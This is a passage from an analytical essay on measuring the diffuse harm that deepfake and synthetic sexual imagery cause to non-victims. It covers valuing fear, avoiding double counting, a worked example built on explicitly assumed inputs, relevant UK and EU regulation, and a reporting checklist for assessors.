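The £52.65 figure depends on how long people are afraid after thinking about ordinary crime. Worry about a saved photograph may follow a different pattern, so multiplying the figure by the number of adults may not give the cost of fearing deepfakes. Two people might also give the same answer to a question about how worried they are but have very different losses. In their estimates for victims, Heeks and colleagues treat moderate anxiety as a loss of 13.3 per cent of full health and mild anxiety as a loss of 3 per cent. On those figures, someone with two hours of moderate anxiety every week loses about 0.0016 QALYs a year, worth £128 at £81,000 per QALY. Someone with mild anxiety all year loses 0.03 QALYs, worth £2,430.

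The other methods also have gaps. Few people buy anything to protect themselves from fake nudes, so measuring spending on protection would miss most of the loss. Using a price per incident requires knowing the number of incidents, and estimates of how many people have been victims of synthetic sexual imagery differ severalfold. The European wellbeing figure is about walking in the dark, so it may not apply to the misuse of generative AI.

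An assessor could fix some of these problems by adding a standard health questionnaire and a question about income to the survey, asking worried people how long their last episode lasted, and keeping a sample of them in a panel. Until somebody collects this data, reporting the number of people affected is more honest than reporting a sum in pounds.

### Counting the same loss twice

Someone who has left a swimming club may say that worry has made her life worse partly because she misses swimming. An assessor who puts a price on her lower wellbeing and then adds the value of the lost swimming counts that loss twice. Willingness to pay is even harder to combine with other figures, because the amount people would pay for less crime may cover less fear, fewer precautions and a smaller chance of becoming a victim.

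Dustmann and Fasani (2016) separate changed behaviour and security spending, which surveys can in principle capture, from fear and distress, which are harder to measure. The distinction helps sort losses into rows, but the same person can still appear in several.

An assessment can also count harm to victims twice. Heeks and colleagues decided against using Dolan and Peasgood's figure because it included victims' fear, and they had already costed victims' emotional harm. In Brenig and Proeger's data, victimised households scored 0.219 points lower on life satisfaction, but only 0.152 points lower after controlling for fear. This suggests that adding a separate cost of fear to the 0.219 would count nearly a third of that loss again.

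Separate assessments of different kinds of misuse can also count the same harm twice. A teacher who takes down her videos because she fears both fake nudes and voice cloning will appear in both assessments, though she has lost only one set of videos. The simplest remedy is to count people before adding anything up, and to publish how many have lost an activity, how many are in distress and how many are in both groups.

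### An example with one million people

This example estimates how many non-victims have lost something because synthetic sexual imagery led them to share fewer pictures. Every input is an assumption that a real assessment would replace with data.

| Assumed input | Low estimate | Middle | High estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults in the population | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Share who are victims | 7% | 4% | 2% |
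| Non-victims who share fewer pictures or none | 10% | 12% | 14% |
| Share of these who give AI misuse as a reason | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| Share of these who would not have changed without it | 60% | 75% | 90% |
| Share of these who lost something they valued | 40% | 55% | 70% |
| **People with a lost activity** | **2,200** | **9,500** | **25,900** |

The middle estimate is:

1,000,000 × 0.96 × 0.12 × 0.20 × 0.75 × 0.55 ≈ 9,500

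The high estimate is almost twelve times the low one because each estimate sets every input to an extreme. The inputs are unlikely to all be at their extremes together, so the true figure is probably nearer the middle if the assumed ranges are sound. Changing one input at a time, while keeping the others at their middle values, shows how much each one contributes to the uncertainty.

| Input changed | Lowest result | Highest result | Difference |
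|---|---|---|---|
| Victims | 9,200 | 9,700 | 500 |
| Share fewer pictures or none | 7,900 | 11,100 | 3,200 |
| Give AI misuse as a reason | 4,800 | 14,300 | 9,500 |
| Would not have changed without it | 7,600 | 11,400 | 3,800 |
| Lost something they valued | 6,900 | 12,100 | 5,200 |

The share who give AI misuse as a reason matters most. Its range represents the gap between people who mention the misuse unprompted and those who agree when an interviewer suggests it. An assessor with money left over should therefore spend it on testing that question. The number of victims, which takes up most of the public argument about deepfakes, hardly affects the result. (With different ranges, another input could come first, so each assessment needs its own version of this table.)

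Sampling error adds further uncertainty. In a survey of 2,000 adults, only about 25 would be non-victims who share fewer pictures, give AI misuse as a reason and have lost something they valued. An estimate based on so few people could be off by about 40 per cent in either direction by chance alone.

Distress should be calculated separately. Suppose worry lowers quality of life "quite a lot" or "a great deal" for 2 per cent of the 960,000 non-victims in the middle case, or 19,200 people. If another 6 per cent say "a little", counting them would raise the total to 76,800. Asking about overall worry instead could inflate the total further, because *Reassessing the fear of crime* found that such questions exaggerate everyday fear.

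If 3,000 of the 19,200 people have also lost an activity, 25,700 people have at least one of the two kinds of harm. Simply adding the two totals would count those 3,000 people twice and give 28,700.

### Who could use the results

AI developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish reports on misuse of their own systems. These mostly describe what somebody tried to do, how the company noticed and which accounts it closed. They are useful for learning about new methods of misuse, but contain little information about people whom nobody targeted. A developer could pay for an independent survey, but could rarely work out its own share of the harm, because people who stop posting seldom know which system they are afraid of. The Grok episode is an exception, since the images appeared under the chatbot's own name.

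The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess the "systemic risks" of their services at least once a year. The assessment must cover foreseeable as well as actual harm, including effects on freedom of expression, civic discourse, gender-based violence and mental wellbeing. A woman's decision to stop posting because of what happened to someone else falls into several of these categories. But the law doesn't specify how to measure fear or avoidance, so a platform can describe the risk in general terms and support that description with figures on the content it removed.

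The Act also lets approved researchers request data from these platforms to study systemic risks. This data could include the weekly totals needed to check survey answers.

Britain's Online Safety Act requires services to assess the risk of illegal content, and it defines harm as physical or psychological. Distress fits that definition better than giving up an activity without being upset. Ofcom, which enforces the Act, expects services to consider user complaints among other evidence, but people who have left a service are unlikely to complain to it about a picture they decided not to post. Ofcom's surveys of internet users could fill this gap, because they already ask about people's experiences online and could add a few questions each year.

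The *International AI Safety Report*, which a panel of experts writes for governments, reviews existing evidence rather than collecting its own. Its 2026 edition concluded that harms such as fraud and non-consensual intimate imagery are well documented, but systematic data on how common and severe they are remain limited. Such a review could cover diffuse harm only if researchers in several countries asked the same questions, because figures from differently worded surveys can't be compared.

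### When fear becomes a target

In the 2000s the British government judged police forces in England and Wales partly by how many residents were very worried about burglary, car crime and violence. A force could improve its figures by catching burglars, but also by sending out reassuring leaflets or putting more officers where people would see them, so better figures didn't necessarily mean that residents were safer.

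Dolan and Peasgood point out that losses from fear can change with politics, media attention and the actions of police and neighbours, even if the risk stays the same. This makes fear a poor target for any organisation that can influence what people hear. If a regulator rewarded a platform for lowering worry about deepfakes, the platform's easiest response might be to display a badge that says "protected from AI misuse". Worry could then fall while strangers kept making deepfakes from users' photographs.

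Avoidance has a similar flaw as a target. A platform could reduce it by prompting nervous users to post again, which would also create more pictures that could be misused. Some organisations have the opposite incentive, since a charity or a security company may attract more money when fear is high.

Reassurance is worthwhile when people overestimate a danger, but a regulator should count lower fear as progress only if independent surveys and searches show that misuse has not risen. Suppose the share of people in distress falls from 3 to 2 per cent in a year while the share of victims rises from 4 to 5 per cent. Those who feel better have benefited, but the platform has not made anyone safer, and some people may have dropped precautions they needed.

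### A minimum checklist

Anyone who publishes an assessment of diffuse harm should report at least:

1. the misuse it covers, in the words respondents heard, and the dates of the survey
2. how researchers found respondents, how many refused and whom the method missed
3. the full questionnaire in its original order, including the introduction
4. the number of victims, people who know a victim, people who have heard of cases and people who were unaware
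5. separate results for non-victims on worry, precautions, avoidance and self-censorship
6. lower and upper figures for lost activity, and figures for distress with and without "a little"
7. how many people named AI misuse unprompted, and how many only when asked
8. the comparison used to estimate cause, and what has to be true for it to work
9. an incident count for the same place and period, with its definition of an incident
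10. how many people appear in more than one row
11. every assumed input, its range and the one that changes the result most
12. any weights or money values, where they came from and whether other reasonable choices would change the ranking
13. who paid for the work, and whether they benefit from a high or a low figure.
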